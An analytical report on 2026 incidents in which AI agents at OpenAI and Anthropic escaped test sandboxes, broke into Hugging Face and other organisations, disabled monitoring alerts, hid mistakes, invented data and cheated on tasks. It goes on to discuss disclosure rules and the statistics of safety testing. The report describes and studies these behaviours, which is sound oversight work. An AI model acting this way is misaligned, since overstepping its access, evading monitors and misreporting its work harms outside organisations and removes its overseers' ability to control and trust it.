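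Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on what the company can undo. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, but it could not take back advice that people had already acted on. It could never have recalled GPT-2 from people who had copied it, and nobody can recall working instructions for a biological weapon once they are released. OpenAI tracks a risk under its framework only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company needs evidence about such harms before it releases a model, however much it might learn from the release.

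The case for gradual release is strong when faults are visible, limited and reversible, but it depends on the early stages really being small. The employees who tried the long-running model knew they were using something new, whereas Hugging Face had no such warning when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test, before the public was supposed to be exposed.

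## What went wrong in AI tests in 2025 and 2026, and what followed?

Two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the company's agents tried to get past the controls that kept it off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, describes the sequence of events and what staff knew at each point. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

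### Nine weeks of warnings

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying, and attacked without success an internal server that supplied software to the company's test machines. Four days later another agent left a note on the same server asking other agents for a file it was missing. Agents working on separate tasks found such notes and added their own.

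| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Turned the server into a message board and reached the internet | One team noticed at around the end of this period |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during a hacking test | Investigated an alarm, traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the takeover, closed the routes the agents had used and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
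| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face | Learned of a break-in from Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July, and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's internal systems | Followed up a new alarm and found that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the break-in |

The hacking test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off. A research model that the company never intended to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers and played a smaller part in the attack.

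The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour separately, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI later gave a narrower account, saying that the agents got into several services with login details that people had left exposed, but attacked only one of those services besides Hugging Face.

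Hugging Face had detected the intrusion first. It reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's public notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

OpenAI took more than a week to shut everything down. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July but did not end all training and use of the research model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version of a related model, which it had overlooked. It has since begun building tools that let staff find and stop every test of a given type. Without such tools, a developer may be unable to stop a test promptly after deciding to do so.

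### Tasks the agents could not finish

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

Training had encouraged this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained and copied the original and received full marks, which made the model more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same while the rate of the more serious kind had risen sharply, so staff who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

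OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for the answers. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that was trying to learn about the scoring. On either account, an agent that has learned to keep going will look for another way to succeed when it can't do so in the intended way.

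An earlier case involved conflicting instructions. OpenAI described it on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. Employees were using a model built to work alone for long periods, and someone had it work on a public contest to train small models quickly. They told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox, then submitted them to the website. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and several later records built on its method.

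This harmed nobody, and the contestants gained. But earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox's limits. The sandbox had a good record partly because those models didn't persist, so that record was poor evidence of how it would perform with a more persistent model.

### Other cases

OpenAI published six more reports on 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, summarised them:

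- An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions to itself into 27 summaries of its own work, some telling it to ignore its developer.
- During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data.
- A model looked for other people's access keys in public, failed to get the company earnings it needed, and made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026 without asking the user, to obtain citations or image-search results.
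- Agents used the internal server as a message board during training.
- Agents that had instructions to share a workbook only as a local file put it on the public internet. The Indian Express dates this to April 2026.

In at least three of these cases, as in May, a model went outside its limits when it couldn't get or share something it needed. The first two are more troubling, because the models' instructions to themselves carried over into later work. OpenAI found that models often followed such instructions to hide mistakes, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The company also warned that six selected cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

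Outsiders reported another case before OpenAI did. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI admitted that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

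In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and gained access to non-public files. OpenAI identified this only in August, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI models picking out material for people to check. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those events were probably trivial, but the number is well above the roughly 30 cases that TechRadar counted from four developers' public disclosures, so the publicly known cases are a minimum.

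Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The Indian Express adds that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

Ten of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs involved unauthorised actions. These differ slightly from the other incidents because the Institute had deliberately let its agents use the internet. It had therefore accepted in advance some risk that they would contact strangers, who had not agreed to that risk.

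### How long it took to tell anyone

| Case | Happened | Company noticed | Told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded to get a citation | October 2025 | Probably after mid-March 2026 | No outsider named | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI: message board in training | From 12 May 2026 | About 26 May | Internal server | August 2026 |
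| OpenAI: Medicare website | June 2026 | August | 10 September | By 13 October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: escape to the internet | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | No outsider named | By 25 September |
| OpenAI: monitoring disabled | 3 and 6 October 2026 | By 20 October | No outsider affected | 20 October |

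The date in the first row is an inference. On 16 September OpenAI said it had observed all six of its new cases in the previous six months, so it seems to have taken at least four months to notice an upload from the previous October.

The delays reported in the two cases measure different things. TechRadar's figure of 72 days for the false tip to the Philadelphia police runs from the tip until Anthropic noticed it. The 84 days reported in the Australian case run from the break-in until OpenAI told the government on 10 September. That puts the break-in on 18 June, which fits The Straits Times' account. OpenAI identified the break-in in August, so it took 44 to 74 days to notice and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. OpenAI may therefore have been about as slow to notice as Anthropic.

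The second delay is harder to excuse because by August OpenAI knew which website its agent had entered, whereas a company can miss an event among 50 petabytes of records. It then told Australia by emailing a public address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the wait and the method. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company should have been much faster.

As a reason for some delay, he also said that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to hear as soon as the company knows anything. A developer can satisfy both by sending a short first notice and a full report later, as American nuclear plants do. Lehane promised Singapore that OpenAI would contact victims immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline.

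An outside organisation that is notified within a day can change its passwords and look for copies of its files before much time has passed. If notice takes 84 days, anyone else who found the same way in has had that long to use it.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting on its models

After the wiki case, OpenAI promised a disclosure policy. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with the six reports. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to avoid oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at every stage from training to general release. A case can qualify even if it harmed nobody and is not part of a wider pattern, so the framework includes near misses.

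Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They then assign it to one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
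| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying outsiders or a wider safety review | None |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation is over, though legal or security concerns can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can take it to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

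OpenAI did reasonably well in an early test of the reporting deadline. On 20 October it reported that agents had weakened or switched off alerts in a system that watches for misbehaviour, during two internal coding tasks. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* dates the two events to 3 and 6 October, so OpenAI published within 12 business days even if the count starts from the first event. A year earlier OpenAI had no such deadline, and its October 2025 upload stayed out of public view for about eleven months.

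But the deadlines are tightest for the cases that matter least to other people. A case where a model invents figures in a closed training run may go on the fast track, while one where a model breaks into a hospital would probably go on the track with no time limit. Drug trials instead set the shortest deadline for deaths and threats to life. Complex cases take longer to investigate, but the 12-day target could at least apply to a first notice.

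The framework also differs from the aviation system that NASA runs, because OpenAI receives the reports, judges them and decides what to publish. An employee who disagrees can appeal only to people who are responsible for the company's products. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that American transparency laws would not cover these events.

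OpenAI can fairly say that its disclosure framework fills a gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had already signed a European code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, but that thousands of agents' posts on a dormant website didn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, hopes the framework will inform shared standards. Those standards would need to define what counts as an incident, or companies that report little will look safer than those that report a lot.

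### What stopped, and who started it again

OpenAI halted parts of its research several times in 2026. The main pauses after the Hugging Face breach were these.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The hacking test, then all work on the research model and models derived from it | Customer products | Staff cleared other models task by task, under new restrictions |
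| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Other research and customer products | OpenAI strengthened its test environments, attacked them itself and expanded monitoring |
| 11 days from late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models, and use without tools | OpenAI cut training off from the internet and had agents attack the new defences |

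Right after the breach, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer than the rest, until 28 August. Help Net Security quoted OpenAI as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but OpenAI did not say in that statement how much evidence would be enough.

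OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and resumed it on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The company announced this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that employees had also resumed using the most advanced models.

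Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. This is much better evidence about the defences than a week without incidents, because the agents were trying to make them fail. Finding several unknown flaws shows that the search worked, but it also makes it more likely that others remain, and a later model may be better at finding them than these agents were.

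OpenAI judged for itself whether its fixes were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. They said agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

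The evidence for restoring access to the long-running model was thinner. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low in severity. But the company had built the new tests from failures like these, so success on them is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure. One of the actions OpenAI rated as low in severity was a command to shut down every program that the model was allowed to stop on one machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out, so it could well be a near miss under the American agencies' terms.

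Anthropic said on 31 August that it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside partners and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later made a separate decision to delay new training by six weeks.

### Is this the normalization of deviance?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's term to the AI industry before any of the 2026 cases. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he argued that companies come to rely on AI agents they know to be unreliable because nothing terrible has happened yet, and mistake the absence of an attack for security. He was writing mainly about products that an attacker can trick with planted instructions, but his argument also describes the first week of July well. OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its servers, knew of no harm to outsiders, and was running the same kind of test again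 two days later.

The records of those weeks also look bad when judged by the questions one would ask about the shuttle's O-rings. The first is whether an event broke an existing limit, and in May agents used the internet without permission. Another is whether the next results stayed within what the explanation predicted. Responders attributed the July takeover to particular flaws in one server and fixed them. If those flaws had been the whole explanation, the agents would have stayed contained, but they got out again the day after the tests resumed.

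Even so, Vaughan's theory fits only part of what happened. At NASA, officials with authority over the boosters reviewed the damage, accepted it and signed waivers. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered, so they could hardly have come to accept it. Vaughan used a separate term, structural secrecy, for the way divisions within an organisation keep information from the people who need it. Structural secrecy better describes the events of May and June, and also what happened to the warning about the Davis-Besse valve.

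Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The alarm on 27 June concerned an agent probing a network. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so the on-call staff had an innocent explanation. In June, as at NASA, work continued unless somebody proved it dangerous. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

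OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it tested this claim on an event whose details it already knew. The monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning reveals about misbehaviour.

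OpenAI's response after July is the best evidence against the charge. An organisation that is getting used to an anomaly reacts less to it each time, but OpenAI reacted more. When an agent gained limited internet access in September, the company stopped a wider range of work than it had in August, even though the event was much smaller than the break-in at Hugging Face. It also published the six cases, although no law that Johnston knew of required it to.

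Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have a more ordinary explanation, which is that basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. Chen partly agrees, blaming both weak security and models that improved faster than OpenAI expected. The evidence for carelessness is good, since a misunderstanding with a partner left Anthropic's test machines online and a configuration error let OpenAI's agent out in September. But this explanation is compatible with Vaughan's. Large computer systems always contain some mistakes, and these agents spend hours searching for them. A developer that knows this and still relies on one setting being correct has accepted the risk of an escape, whether or not anyone formally approved it.

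The two cases of disabled monitoring are harder to judge. They happened inside the company within a week of the restart and harmed no one outside it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised further reviews and stricter requirements but said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what its agents had done. The company was still assessing whether the cases pointed to a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Admitting this uncertainty publicly is better than inventing a cause, but NASA also put a crew aboard Starliner while some of its thruster failures remained unexplained.

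## How much clean testing justifies the next stage?

After OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, the agents stayed contained for one day before they got out again. One clean day was too little evidence that the repairs had worked. The amount of clean testing needed depends on how rare an incident has to be, and it can be calculated under simple assumptions.

### Three divided by the rate

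If every test run has the same chance p of an incident, and no run affects another, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that causes an incident once in 10,000 runs on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 runs without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the model's incident rate is below one in 10,000.

Testers commonly require enough clean runs that a model with an incident rate of p per run would complete them all without an incident only 5 per cent of the time. The required number of runs, n, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). When p is small, n is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one incident occurs.

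Statisticians say that such a record gives 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a model with a rate of one in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below one in 10,000. To calculate that chance, testers also have to state what they believed about the rate before the test.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated the chance of continued operation without failure for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is t ÷ (t + s), so there is a 50% chance of getting through another t hours. The same formula works for runs instead of hours. The table applies both calculations to a model that has completed 30,000 clean runs.

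| Size of the next stage | Average number of incidents if the rate is one in 10,000 | Chance of no incident, starting with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 runs | 3 | 50% |
| 300,000 runs | 30 | 9% |
| 20 million runs | 2,000 | 0.15% |

How far a clean record justifies the next stage therefore depends on how much larger that stage is. If a developer doubled the size of each stage after a clean one, it would face about six incidents per stage at the highest incident rate consistent with its evidence, but it would need ten doublings to get from 30,000 runs to 20 million. Whether six incidents are tolerable depends on how badly each would harm people, which is the judgement that regulators of rockets and factories make when they set their limits.

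### 275 million miles

For driverless cars, the formula requires more testing than is practical. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent, assuming it was the same as the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

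Measuring the rate of more common events takes much less driving. People have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so roughly 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that driverless cars crash less often than people do. California's minimum of 50,000 test miles per phase is far below even that. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

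These calculations assume that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. A co-author of a later reanalysis objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, that developers would take precautions that give some confidence in advance, so the useful question is how much the driving adds. The co-author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. In an extreme case given by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins.

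### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them a model broke into the systems of a real organisation (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Six incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, but luck could easily have made the count higher or lower. If the true average for that many runs were 13.1, six or fewer incidents would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 2.2, six or more would be equally rare. Dividing these two averages by 141,006 gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. A million similar runs would produce about 43 incidents on average, with an interval of 16 to 93. If the reviewers caught only half of all incidents, the average doubles to about 85, with an interval of 31 to 185.

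The calculation is correct only if the six events were independent, and they were not. Four of the runs were repeats of one evaluation, and in all four the model attacked the same company. Anthropic counts three incidents, which would give 21 per million, with an interval of 4 to 62.

The denominator is a bigger problem. BTW Media argues that the figure of 141,006 describes how many runs were reviewed and shouldn't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task, date and opportunity to do harm. Later findings support this. In September Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. This seventh run can't simply be added to the six, because it came from outside the 141,006. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training tasks, and found no other case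 as serious. Seven in 481 million is nearly 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, even though the known incidents are almost the same.

The UK AI Security Institute's trial, which allowed internet access by design, suggests the opposite, since 10 of its 122 runs (about 8 per cent) involved unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies the model in that incident as Claude Mythos 5, which was also responsible for one of Anthropic's own three incidents. The Institute counted lesser actions as well as break-ins, but that can hardly explain a rate nearly 2,000 times higher.

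The count also depends on how serious an event must be to qualify as an incident. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, Anthropic disclosed further cases in October that it considered less serious, including 20 incomplete visa applications that its agents had submitted to the US State Department. A developer should therefore define an incident before the test, because choosing the definition afterwards can make almost any record look clean.

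Even doubling the figures to allow for missed incidents assumes that the reviewers miss incidents at random. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have caught all but one of the incidents it examined. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When monitoring catches most incidents but misses the worst, testing looks safer than it was, and multiplying the count does not correct for this.

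### Where the assumptions fail

An incident rate depends on the set-up as well as the model. In a simulated copy of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that one run in 20,000 has both an internet connection left open by mistake and a task that the model can't solve without it. A model that does harm in 80 per cent of such runs causes 40 incidents per million runs, close to the figure above. If a careless contractor raises the share of such runs to one in 200, the same model causes 4,000 per million. Tests on properly closed machines could not have predicted this increase, however many were run.

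But the model usually changes between stages. In the same simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions roughly 30 per cent of the time, so a record from Mythos 5 would have overstated their rate of harmful actions. A change can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A developer that retrains a model after 30,000 clean runs can't simply carry those runs over to the new version.

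Runs can also influence each other. If 30,000 runs are split into groups of 100, and the agents in each group share a server and copy one another, the developer may have only 300 independent observations. A clean record then shows that incidents affect fewer than one group in 100, and a single incident may involve 100 agents. For the same reason, the 1,200 OpenAI agents that traded messages before the Hugging Face attack were closer to one independent observation than to 1,200.

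A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the company is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Tests overstate the danger of a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real, but the more worrying error is to understate the danger of one that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. The company also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. More runs don't correct these errors, because every run has the same bias.

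Finally, a count of incidents doesn't measure their severity. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cost £1,000 each and the hundredth costs £10 million. The average cost is then about £101,000. But there is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 30 incidents will include none of the expensive ones, and a tester who saw only that sample would estimate the average at £1,000. Testers should therefore calculate a separate bound for severe events. Even if all 141,006 runs had been independent and free of catastrophe, they would have shown only that catastrophes occur in fewer than about one run in 47,000.

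### Looking at the results more than once

A drug trial's monitoring board reviews the data while the trial is still running, and an AI developer should also review results before the last run. But the more often they look, the more likely they are to see an alarming result by chance.

Suppose the current model breaks a minor rule in one run in 100, and a developer tests its successor over 1,000 runs. If the successor is no worse, it will break the rule ten times on average, and 16 times or more only 4.9 per cent of the time. So 16 is a reasonable threshold for stopping if the developer checks only once, at the end. Now suppose the developer also checks after 500 runs, when the average is five breaches, and decides to stop at ten or more, which would happen by chance 3.2 per cent of the time. Each threshold alone keeps false alarms below 5 per cent, but a successor that is no worse now has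 two chances to reach one, so the overall rate of false alarms rises to 6.5 per cent.

The developer can correct for this by raising the first threshold from 10 to 12 and keeping the final threshold at 16, which brings the overall rate back to 5.0 per cent. Statisticians call such a set of thresholds a group-sequential boundary because they apply it after each group of results.

The problem grows with the number of looks. In a standard test for a difference in either direction, five equally spaced looks at the usual 5 per cent threshold produce a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time, and ten looks about 19 per cent. Two common corrections are Pocock's boundary, which requires the same strength of evidence at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which requires very strong evidence early on and only slightly stronger evidence than usual at the end. The table gives the required difference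 between two groups, measured in standard deviations of the differences that chance alone would produce.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

In Pfizer's torcetrapib trial, 82 people died in one group and 51 in the other. If the groups were the same size, the standardized difference is (82 − 51) ÷ √133, or about 2.7. With five planned looks at the data, that would have crossed Pocock's boundary at any look, but O'Brien and Fleming's only from the third onwards.

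Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms makes a trial more likely to miss a real problem. If the successor in the small example breaks the rule twice as often as the current model, a threshold of ten would stop the trial at the halfway point 54 per cent of the time, and a threshold of 12 only 30 per cent. Drug trials accept this partly because stopping too soon can deprive patients of a useful medicine. When an AI test endangers outsiders who gain nothing from it, a false alarm delays the developer, but missing a real problem may do much more harm to somebody else. The developer should therefore tolerate more false alarms in such tests, and a sensible threshold for break-ins at real organisations is one.

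Repeated attempts can also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a company requires 30,000 clean runs and, after each incident, makes a repair and restarts the count. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true incident rate is one in 10,000 runs, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 30,000. The chance of succeeding within five attempts is 23 per cent, and within 14 it is 51 per cent. The company can then truthfully report 30,000 clean runs. To prevent this, the gate's criteria should limit the number of attempts or require a longer record after each failure, and the report should include the failed attempts.

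### Can anyone certify a very low rate?

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing could never show that software meets a limit as low as the airliner designers' one in a billion per flight hour. Their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for a failure among 10,000 copies running at once, and they would need to see several failures for a good estimate.

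Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, which is to fit a curve to past repairs and predict when the failure rate will be low enough as programmers find and remove faults. For one experimental program, the curve reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In their example from a command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

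A good track record with earlier products does not supply the missing evidence either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five safe models that chance is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the sixth is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth resembles the others, but AI developers build each new model to do things its predecessors couldn't.

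This pessimism has limits. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) maintains that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Strigini (2025) acknowledges that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. But nobody had decades of safe operation as evidence when the first aircraft of each type took off. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also accepts that prior testing can't give a low enough bound for systems such as avionics.

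In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems statistically. A public authority would first set the failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer would then test samples of the system's behaviour and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, without anyone having to understand its inner workings. The system would pass if this limit were no higher than the accepted rate, and would have to be retested after any material update.

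A tool called RoMA estimates how likely an altered picture is to fool a network, such as one that spots pedestrians so that a car can brake. It makes many slightly altered copies of one picture, for instance with added glare, and records the network's confidence in its top wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the chance of an error. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

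The best part of the proposal is its first step, which would require an authority to publish the probability of disaster it would accept before testing began. AI companies' frameworks do not state one. Outsiders could also repeat the test and catch a false claim. But for the braking system Levy and Perl choose a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and their statistical method would need too many samples to show that a system meets it. The formula they use for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, requires about ln 100 ÷ (2 × margin²) samples for 99 per cent confidence, and the margin can't be larger than the limit. Even if one picture counted as a whole hour of driving, the test would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future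 work.

The bell curve lets the tool estimate the chance of events too rare to appear in the sample. However, with a few thousand scores, testers can check only whether the middle of the curve fits, and a one-in-a-billion failure lies far out in the tail. In one check on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that a model would withstand 94.44 per cent of the alterations, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 per cent. That is very accurate for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl also report that language models' scores under such errors often fail the bell-curve check, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds unless testers narrow the conditions or count every case.

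For AI agents, covering the range of conditions is harder than collecting a large enough sample. RoMA measures random disturbances, such as misspellings, and excludes deliberate attacks. Anthropic's models broke into companies because a machine that should have been offline was online. An authority could have certified the models against every misspelling without discovering that problem.

The method becomes practical when the limit on the failure rate is less strict. A limit of one in 1,000 needs about 2.3 million samples, or about 4,600 with the simpler zero-incident formula if none fails. AI developers can also collect evidence much faster than aircraft makers, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for a similar speedup in systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check it in a tenth of a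 second, testing would take only 16 days. They noted that this does not help with flight control, because that software takes about ten or more inputs a second and nobody can slow it down.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back on the pair's earlier paper, observes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so more now depends on whether the test equipment and the means of judging the results can be trusted. Anthropic had 141,006 runs to examine, and its problem was that the test environment was not what the company thought it was.

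They also deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people are willing to pay for. If the evidence can't show that a system meets the requirement, a society can refuse to use it or openly accept a looser requirement for its early life. They regard the second choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence. An AI developer with 30,000 clean and independent runs could honestly claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 for that model in that set-up, and would then have to ask whether the people exposed to the next stage find that rate low enough.

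## Who oversees AI tests from outside, and what must be reported?

People exposed to a test can't judge whether its incident rate is low enough unless somebody tells them about the incidents. No American agency licenses AI tests. CNA explained in September 2026 that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour in a test if it has caused no concrete harm. Three states and the European Union have passed reporting laws, but these cover less of what happened in 2026 than their titles suggest.

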